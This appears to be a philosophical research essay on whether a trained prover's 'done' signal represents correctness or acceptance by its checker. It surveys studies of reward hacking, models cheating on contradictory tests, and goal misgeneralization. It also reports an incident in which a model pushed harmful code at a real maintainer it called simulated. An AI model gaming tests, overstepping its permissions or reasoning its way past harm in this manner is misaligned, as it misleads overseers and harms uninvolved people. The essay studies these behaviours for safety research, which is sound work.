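Developers can find out whether a proof is correct by running a checker, running a different checker, or reading the proof. In a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation", Dretske argued that an animal with two ways of detecting something represents the thing itself rather than either signal. If the argument carries over to trained models, developers might give "done" the content *correct* by training with several checkers.

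### The snake and its signals

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson explains the argument with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. The snake causes an image on the rat's retina or a vibration in its ear, and either is enough to turn on the same internal state. Since each signal can turn the state on without the other, the state can't be about the image or the vibration. The snake causes both signals, so the state is about the snake.

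Dretske admitted that the argument doesn't help with an animal that has only one detector. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down along the earth's magnetic field, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can steer them up into the oxygen. This is a mistake if the state of their internal magnets means *less oxygen this way*, but not if it means *magnetic north this way*, and Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple creature settles which it means.

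Dretske's 1981 book uses a voltmeter as an example of a system that gets its information by only one route. The voltage can reach the pointer only through a current, a magnetic field and a twisting force, so the pointer carries information about these as well as the voltage. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a blog post on Dretske's work, quotes his conclusion: "This is why voltmeters do not believe anything." A model that learns about correctness only through one checker's message resembles the voltmeter.

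Still, a state can be about something distant even if only one route connects them. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, points out that someone who is deaf in one ear can describe a trumpet solo, and we wouldn't say they are thinking about an eardrum. A model with one checker might also represent correctness, but Dretske's argument would give us no reason to think so.

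### Learning new signals

One could object that the rat's state might mean *this image or that sound*. Dretske answered that some animals can learn new signals. The rat might learn to recognise the snake's smell, for example, and the smell would then turn on the same state, so no fixed list of signals stays correct as the rat learns. Dretske concluded that if the state has one function throughout, it is to indicate "the condition (F) for which these diverse stimuli are signs", which here is the presence of a snake.

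In the comments on the blog post, the philosopher Dan Ryder replies that the list may be long but is not infinite. If learning only adds signals, the full list of signals the rat ever learns to use doesn't change either. Ryder also questions why the function should stay the same. People who start with one muddled concept of mass and weight later separate the two, so learning can change what a concept means. The rat's need to avoid snakes may stay the same even if its state indicates different things at different times. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a study of Fodor and Dretske, likewise concludes that the appeal to learning does not ensure that misrepresentation is possible.

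Garson defends a revised version in which the state never means a list of signals, even at a single moment. In teleosemantics, what a state means depends on functions, and no mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to one particular list. The mechanism's function is to respond to "whatever sensory stimuli the association mechanism happens to recruit". This rules out every fixed list, but it raises a new rival content, *whatever signals the animal learns to use*, which is harder to rule out.

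### Perceptual constancy

A tennis ball seems to stay about the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses such constancies to explain how perception can be about external objects. On this account, a perceptual state has a distal content only if it comes from a mechanism that produces the same state from widely varying sensory inputs. Because many different retinal images can produce the same perception of the ball's size, no single image is its normal cause. Its normal cause is the ball's real size.

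Schulte adds two conditions. The naturalness condition makes the content the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes, which excludes a long list of retinal images. The immediacy condition selects the cause nearest to the state if several are equally natural. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that snap at red insects because they need potassium. Neander's solution, on which we respond to nearer things as a means of responding to farther ones, would allow the toad's state to mean *rich in potassium*, whereas the immediacy condition makes it mean *red*.

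Garson has three objections:

- A constancy mechanism is only one way of connecting many signals to one state. Schulte supports it with the argument that Dretske gave for the general case, so he gives no reason for the restriction. Schulte could reply that he is explaining only perception, but Garson prefers the more general theory.
- The naturalness condition is ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to remove unwanted disjunctions. Dretske relies instead on the fact that some animals learn new signals.
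- The immediacy condition solves a different problem. Red and rich in potassium are two properties of the same insect, so choosing between them doesn't tell us how a state can be about an insect rather than a retina.

Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that these criticisms are mistaken and that Garson's alternative isn't viable, partly because of a "problem of changing response functions".

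A model that judges its proof before the verdict could have something like a constancy mechanism. If "done" stays on when someone renames the variables in a valid proof or reorders two lemmas that don't depend on each other, then its content isn't any single pattern of text. But the checker's verdict also stays the same under these changes, so this constancy doesn't favour *correct* over *accepted*.

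For a model that sees the verdict, Schulte's conditions may even favour acceptance, because *accepted by the program in place* doesn't look disjunctive and acceptance is nearer to "done" than correctness is. Using several checkers could help here, since *accepted by checker A or by checker B* does look disjunctive.

### Two checkers, two arrangements

Suppose checkers A and B both accept every valid proof. A also accepts one wrong proof, *a*, which B rejects, and B accepts another, *b*, which A rejects. The developers could choose one checker at random for each attempt, or require both to accept the proof. As before, the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure.

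| Proof submitted | Reward when A checks | Reward when B checks | Average reward, alternating | Reward, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| *b* | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Any other wrong proof | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Joint checking rewards neither *a* nor *b*, but alternating the checkers still rewards each half the time. If the model can't find a valid proof under alternation, submitting *a* earns 0 on average, which is better than the −1 for an ordinary failure. If it can tell which checker is running, it can earn 1 every time by giving *a* to A and *b* to B.

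The joint arrangement is therefore safer, but Dretske's argument fits only the alternating one, because it requires different signals that are each sufficient alone, as sight and sound are for the rat. In a model that sees the verdict, A's acceptance turns "done" on in some attempts and B's acceptance turns it on in others, so "done" represents neither A's acceptance nor B's. If neither *a* nor *b* ever came up in training, all the accepted proofs had correctness in common.

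The two verdicts must also reach the model as different signals. If the training software translates both into the word "accepted", the model receives only one signal, and the objection about a single retinal pattern applies again. Even if the signals differ, the content *accepted by whichever checker is running* fits every attempt. A fixed pair of checkers can't exclude this content, just as sight and sound alone couldn't exclude *this image or that sound*. Dretske's answer would require the model to be able to learn from further checkers.

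For a model that judges first, the checkers aren't signals, since they influence "done" only through past updates. A defender could adapt the argument by saying that updates preserved "done" under both checkers, so the function of "done" can't depend on either one in particular. But every checker also leads to the same recorded reward, so extra checkers do little to show that a model's goal is correctness.

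### When every checker must accept

In joint checking, neither verdict is enough to turn "done" on, so "accepted by both" is a single condition and not a choice between two signals. Let V be the set of valid proofs, and let F_A and F_B be the wrong proofs that each checker accepts. The proofs that can earn a reward are

alternating: V ∪ F_A ∪ F_B

joint: V ∪ (F_A ∩ F_B)

In the example, F_A and F_B have no members in common, so the joint set is exactly V. *Correct* and *accepted by both* then agree on every text, and no bug case separates them. They are still different contents, because they could disagree if someone tampered with both checkers.

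Dan Lloyd proposed a theory of content for systems that need two signals at once. His imaginary creature, Squint, has two light detectors whose fields of view cross, and a unit that turns on only when both detectors fire. Lloyd held that the unit represents the single event that is most probable when the unit is on, which he took to be a light where the fields cross. On this view, Squint makes a mistake if two separate lights each set off one detector.

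Aizawa objects that an event nearer to Squint is more probable. Light from the crossing point can set off the unit only if it travels to both detectors, so that journey must be at least as likely as the light at the crossing point. The journey also counts as one event by Lloyd's own standards. The same applies to a model that sees the joint verdict. If "done" turns on only when both checkers accept, then

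P(both accept | "done") = 1 ≥ P(correct | "done")

Under Lloyd's theory, the joint arrangement never favours *correct*. If the checkers all accept the same wrong proof, acceptance can be more probable than correctness, and the theory would then favour acceptance. If they share no wrong proof, the two are equally probable, and Lloyd counted a state as ambiguous when there is a tie.

Adding a second checker may not reduce the number of wrong proofs that pass. Aizawa imagines a version of Squint whose two detectors together cover only what one of them covered before, so the extra detector doesn't narrow down where the light is. Similarly, two copies of the same checker would have the same faults.

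Separately written checkers are better, but they can still accept the same wrong proof. If each had an independent 1 in 10¹² chance of accepting a random wrong submission, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in 10²⁴. But a proof that a person or model has searched for is not a random submission. The false Collatz proof exploited unrelated faults in two checkers at once, according to Lean's July release note (2026), so F_A and F_B can overlap even if the programs share no mistakes.

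### Checks that the model devises

The list of possible signals would be more open-ended if a model could devise its own checks. A prover might test a claim about whole numbers on the first thousand cases, compare a consequence of the claim with a known result, or rewrite its proof for Rocq. Even a released model with fixed parameters could invent a check during an attempt and use the result to turn "done" on, though it might have to reinvent the check next time.

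This seems to meet Dretske's condition, but whether it does depends on why the model relies on a new check. An animal learns that a tone signals danger because the tone has accompanied an older signal, such as a light. The tone then indicates the light as well as the danger. Similarly, if the model adopts a check because the check's results have matched checker A's, those results are evidence of A's acceptance as well as of correctness. The content could then remain *accepted by A, or likely to be*, however many checks the model adds.

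The case for correctness would be stronger if the model sometimes let a new check override A, for instance by turning "done" off after finding a counterexample to a theorem that A had accepted. But this again requires a case where A accepts a wrong proof, and Dretske's argument was attractive partly because it didn't need one. The model might instead adopt a check because it understands why a counterexample refutes a theorem. That would be good evidence that it represents correctness, but the explanation would already assume that some of its states are about truth or validity.

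If the model does keep adding checks without tying them all to A, Garson's wording for the rat suggests the content *accepted by any checker that would be used*. This could mean that at least one checker accepts the proof, or that all of them do. On the first reading, a wrong proof counts if even one faulty checker accepts it, and every text counts if one of the checkers is a program that accepts everything. On the second, each additional checker can exclude wrong proofs, but also valid ones.

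Even careful checkers don't accept every valid proof. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* gives test results for a Lean kernel that its developers wrote from scratch. The kernel gave no wrong verdicts in tests with a specified verdict, but it failed to reach a verdict in five of them. One was "navier-stokes-euler", which a checker was supposed to accept. If "done" required acceptance by every checker, including this one, those proofs wouldn't count as done even if they were correct.

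We could avoid both problems by including only good checkers, but we would then have to say what makes a checker good. If the model or its developers drop a checker because it gives incorrect verdicts, *accepted by the checkers that would be used* comes close to meaning *correct*. The phrase differs from *correct* only where the selection fails, such as when nobody notices a fault that all the remaining checkers share. If they drop a checker because it disagrees with A, the phrase comes close to meaning *accepted by A*.

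### Counterfactuals about other checkers

To apply Dretske's argument, we ask whether "done" would have come on for a valid proof if B had checked it, or if the model had used a check that nobody has written yet. Developers can investigate many such cases with ordinary valid proofs and sound checkers. We don't have to consider what would happen if the model submitted the bug proof or overwrote its checker, or decide which of those cases is nearer. If the argument works, it favours *correct*, and with that content "done" would be false of the bug proof.

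A prover trained with only one checker might still respond suitably to others. If it started as a language model, it could probably interpret a message from Rocq the first time it received one. But it might respond in the same way to a message from a program that accepts everything. Dretske could say that this program's message isn't a sign of correctness, so a model that went on learning would eventually stop responding to it that way. But if the only correction came from the reward, and that program also determined the reward, training would give the model no reason to change its response.

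## What models do when passing and correctness separate

Even if a model's training record fits both "is correct" and "passes the checker", researchers can give the trained model an actual case where the two differ and see what it does. Most such experiments use games or programming tasks, because researchers can create these cases themselves instead of waiting for someone to find a fault in a proof checker.

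### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" called for the same behavior throughout training. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

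The agents' scores could have hidden this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 such levels still got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. But a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent's small lead could be because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In the new levels, touching the coin still earned the reward, and reaching the end earned nothing. Whyte's principle identifies basic desires by what would reinforce the behaviour, so it implies that the agent wanted the coin. Because it ran straight past the coin, it is hard to defend this conclusion by supposing that the agent falsely believed the coin was at the end. The end of the level is more like the recognisable features of a proof, which accompany correctness in training but are different from both correctness and acceptance.

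In a variation from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could lie anywhere in the last 20% of a training level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, so a small difference in training between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level was enough to make it pursue the coin. Developers could similarly penalise a prover for some invalid proofs that the checker accepts, but only for faults they already know about.

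### Only honest answers in training

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model became more likely to cheat even though none of its training answers contained cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating one input as a special case. A system prompt told the model to do this if necessary, and it did so 28% of the time.

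The researchers kept only the honest programs and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. It cheated less when they kept the prompt during fine-tuning.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each program probably explains this result. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one of them was wrong. Fine-tuning made both this reasoning and the honest programs more likely. Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, concludes that training reinforces the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. One commenter replied that an update tends to make whatever change most easily raises the text's probability, which may not be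 to strengthen the computation that originally produced it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help settle the disagreement, but Azarbal and colleagues had not tried it.

The training record here favoured correctness more than the one in the running example does. An honest program fails the incorrect test, so the training answers did not pass every test. A theory based only on the outcomes training favoured would therefore rule out passing as the goal. If a theory also considers which internal processes training preserved, it would have to take the reasoning about tests into account.

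The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and not reinforcement learning. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 software repair tasks from SWE-bench so that the tests contradicted the specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected value, for example requiring a function to return 5 when the right answer was 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the right test and added one that contradicted it. They told models to put the specification ahead of the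 tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.

| Tasks | Condition | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs, one-off | strict prompt | 76% |
| Repairs, conflicting | strict prompt | 54% |
| Repairs, conflicting | looser prompt | 66% |
| Repairs, conflicting | strict prompt, with the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |
| Puzzles, one-off | strict prompt | 2.9% |
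| Puzzles, conflicting | looser prompt | 92% |
| Puzzles, conflicting | strict prompt | 1% |

The strict prompt instructed the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. This instruction had a very large effect on the puzzle results, although the model's parameters were the same, so we can't infer the model's general goal from one row. The option to stop had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3, reducing its rate from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

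In ImpossibleBench, every correct answer fails the tests, so a model can't pass honestly. The checker in the running example accepts every correct proof, so a model whose goal is correctness loses almost nothing by being honest. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the benchmark's 348 one-off repair tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because the altered test file was broken (some didn't compile, for instance). The published rates for repairs may therefore be somewhat inaccurate. Only one puzzle in each version had a broken test file.

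### Benchmarks from 2026

In *SpecBench* (2026), both correct programs and some incorrect ones could pass every test. Agents built 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature on its own, but the researchers hid other tests that combined features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of these failures may come from deliberate shortcuts, and others may be ordinary bugs, since software often fails when its parts have to work together.

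*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that agents could also do honestly. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether each improvement was genuine, although GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents. The cheating rate averaged 57% over seven agents and three tasks, ranging from 21% to 76%. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38%, but the average fell only from 60% to 54%. Agents therefore cheat even when they could do the task honestly, so the impossible tasks don't fully explain the cheating.

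Other researchers vary the training. In *Countdown-Code*, which resembles the tampering case, a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or alter the program that tests its answer. Models learned to cheat from fine-tuning data in which as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact checker with several weaker ones. Reinforcement learning with the exact checker raised accuracy on new problems from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. One weaker checker tested only whether the features a model cited were enough to explain a decision. Late in training, a model cited eight features when only three mattered, and the checker's score did not reveal the problem. Unlike the bug proof, this fault was easy to reach in training, so the exact and faulty checkers produced different models.

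### Changing a stated fact

During a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project. The model described the project's maintainer as simulated, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

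Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, the model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, adding statements or evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

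After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

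Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in its review of other cybersecurity incidents. Alternatively, the model's safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but the researchers didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

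They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that the simulated results were fabricated.

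This exercise was about permission, but the method would also work for a prover. Developers could write two statements into its summary, one about whether a certain proof is valid and one about whether the checker will accept it, and change one while keeping the other fixed. A model that aims for correctness should respond to changes in the first statement, and a model that aims for acceptance should respond to changes in the second. This also avoids impossible suppositions, because we can tell the model that a valid proof is invalid without supposing that it is.

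### Whether the model noticed

A model that submits a flawed proof without detecting the flaw may still have the goal of correctness, since mathematicians who care about the truth also publish mistakes. If the model detects the flaw and submits the proof anyway, it is much harder to argue that its goal is to produce correct proofs.

Here, a model "registers" a flaw if it has an internal state that distinguishes the flawed proof from a sound one and can affect more than the decision to submit. For example, the model might avoid using the result in later work, try to repair the faulty step, or point it out when asked.

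A fair test also requires that the model expect the flawed proof to pass, because otherwise a model that aims for acceptance would also have a reason to hold it back. The model must also have an alternative to submitting the proof, such as reporting that it has found none. GPT-5's fall from 54% to 9% in ImpossibleBench suggests that many models submit bad work partly because they have no other way to finish.

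The table shows what each result would support if the test met these conditions.

| Flaw registered? | Proof submitted? | Success semantics | Asymmetric dependence | Teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | correctness and acceptance both still fit as the goal | the proof may be one more cause of "done", but we still have to test what its effect depends on | on Neander's theory, "done" probably represents familiar features of proofs |
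| yes | yes | acceptance or reward fits better as the goal | *accepted* fits better if "done" is on | the state that registered the flaw may represent validity, but the goal's history is the same |
| yes | no | correctness fits better as the goal | *correct* fits better if "done" is off | the state that registered the flaw may represent validity, but the goal's history is the same |
| no | no | little evidence either way | little evidence either way | little evidence either way |

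The test helps success semantics most. If other evidence shows that the model believes the proof is invalid, we can't explain the submission by a false belief that the proof is correct. We therefore can't change the belief and the goal we attribute to the model together, as we could under Whyte's principles.

Asymmetric dependence concerns what activates "done", so whether the model submits the proof matters only indirectly. If the model detects the flaw and submits the proof anyway, but "done" stays inactive, then "done" could mean *correct* even though the model's goal is to get the proof accepted.

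The test is least informative for a theory based on selection history, because nothing that happens in the test can change which effects helped preserve the model's states in training. On Neander's theory, we can still use the test to learn which differences between proofs the model can detect, and this limits what its states could represent.

Even the second row doesn't establish that the model's goal is acceptance. The goal might be to get a reward, to keep people using the model, or to follow an instruction to submit something. The third row also has other possible explanations. A model might hold back a flawed proof because it suspects a test, as the newer Claude models often did in the institute's exercises, or because it expects someone to expose the error.

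A sceptic could also reinterpret the state that registers the flaw, for example as representing what the checker's programmers would want to reject. This is a form of Kripke's objection that dispositions alone don't determine which responses are errors. The test therefore works only if we can assign content to some of the model's states before we ask about the others.

### Where the experiments fall

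Some of the cheating in ImpossibleBench clearly belongs in the second row. In one task, the tests required a single value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that equaled any string, and added a comment that this was to satisfy the tests. A programmer could hardly do this without noticing that the tests were unusual.

Other cases are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace some outdated settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated one. The model complied with the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. If it misunderstood, the case belongs in the first row. Many of the hidden-test failures in SpecBench could belong there too.

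Mythos 5 is hard to classify because we have conflicting evidence about what it registered. When the researchers asked directly, it said the target was real, but while working it often didn't consider whether it was. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 could use the information to answer questions, but it may not have used it to decide what to do.

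The result counts against the simple claim that the model's goal was to finish the task within its limits and that it was just misinformed about the maintainer. After the edits, it had the right information and still attacked. But the model may never have used this information while it was working. Deciding between these explanations requires a more exact account of what it means for a model to register information than we can get from its answers.

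### Whether the test creates what it finds

One objection is that a test of this kind may create a disposition instead of revealing one. Telling a prover that its checker has a fault may lead it to try something it would never have tried otherwise, and asking whether a particular line is valid may lead it to check a line it would have skipped.

A defender can reply that the parameters don't change during the test. The model was already disposed to respond this way to this prompt, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Researchers can also limit the influence of their questions by asking a separate copy of the model, as Järviniemi and colleagues effectively did. They can compare the effect of mentioning a fault with that of mentioning something irrelevant, such as the checker's version number.

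This reply shows that the disposition existed, but the model has many dispositions, and we still have to decide which of them bear on its goal. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under one prompt and 1% under another. It could have a different goal under each prompt, or a single goal of doing whatever the user seems to want, given the prompt. Results from many prompts can help us decide, because a goal that explains all of them is more plausible than one that explains only a few.

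Tests that improve the model's ability to notice flaws have a similar problem. A model that would hold back the bug proof after a hint resembles Whyte's person who would refuse imitation cherries if they could taste the difference. We learn what the model would do with information it lacked. This is still useful evidence about its goal, provided the hint doesn't also suggest which response the developers want.

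### Whether the test changes the history

Another objection is that training the model to reject the bug proof may change the content of "done", as learning to ignore pellets might for Bergman's frog. If it does, we can't learn from the result what the state meant before the training.

Testing a copy with fixed parameters answers this objection for most benchmarks, because nothing the copy does leads to an update and its training history stays the same as the original's. It doesn't answer the objection for experiments that train on the new cases. The CoinRun agent trained with coins in different places was a different agent, so its success doesn't show that the original had learned to pursue coins. Even brief training can matter, since 146 examples were enough to change how GPT-4o-mini treated tests.

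A model can also learn during a single attempt, even though its parameters are fixed. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate across all the models on the conflicting repairs rose from 33% to 38%. A model's first submission is therefore the best evidence of what it would do when it encounters a flaw, because later submissions partly reflect what it has learned from being rejected.

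### What internal activations could add

The two-by-two test depends on knowing whether the model has registered the flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) observes that evaluations often rely on a language model that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards. That reasoning may omit something that affected the agent's behaviour, or include an argument that didn't.

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. They often train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a property, such as whether an answer is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that a probe that works in one setting may not work in another.

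In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Training raised human approval of the model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved their correctness. Wen and colleagues then tried a probe that had scored 99.3% at detecting deliberately planted faults in another model's programs, where guessing would score 50%. The probe did no better than chance on the unintended errors.

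This failure has at least two possible explanations. The probe may have learned to recognise something specific to the planted faults, or the model's activations may have contained no information about its own errors. Only the second explanation would put the model in the first row of the table.

A probe for correctness also needs correctly labeled examples. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record can't supply them if the checker is the only source of information about correctness. The prompts, answers, verdicts and even gradients can be the same no matter which of two different sets of accepted answers is correct. A probe trained on this record might therefore detect acceptance instead. To tell whether it does, researchers would need invalid proofs that the checker accepts, such as the false Lean proofs from 2026, labeled by people who know they are invalid.

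Suppose researchers used such proofs and found two states in a prover, one that tracks whether a proof is valid and another that tracks whether the prover expects it to be accepted. They could suppress each state separately in a copy of the model and see whether it still submitted the false proofs. If only suppressing the second state stopped the submissions, the model would belong in the second row of the table, regardless of its stated reasons. If they found only one state, and it was active for both valid and false proofs, they would have no evidence that the model had detected the flaw. Its submissions would still be consistent with a goal of either correctness or acceptance.
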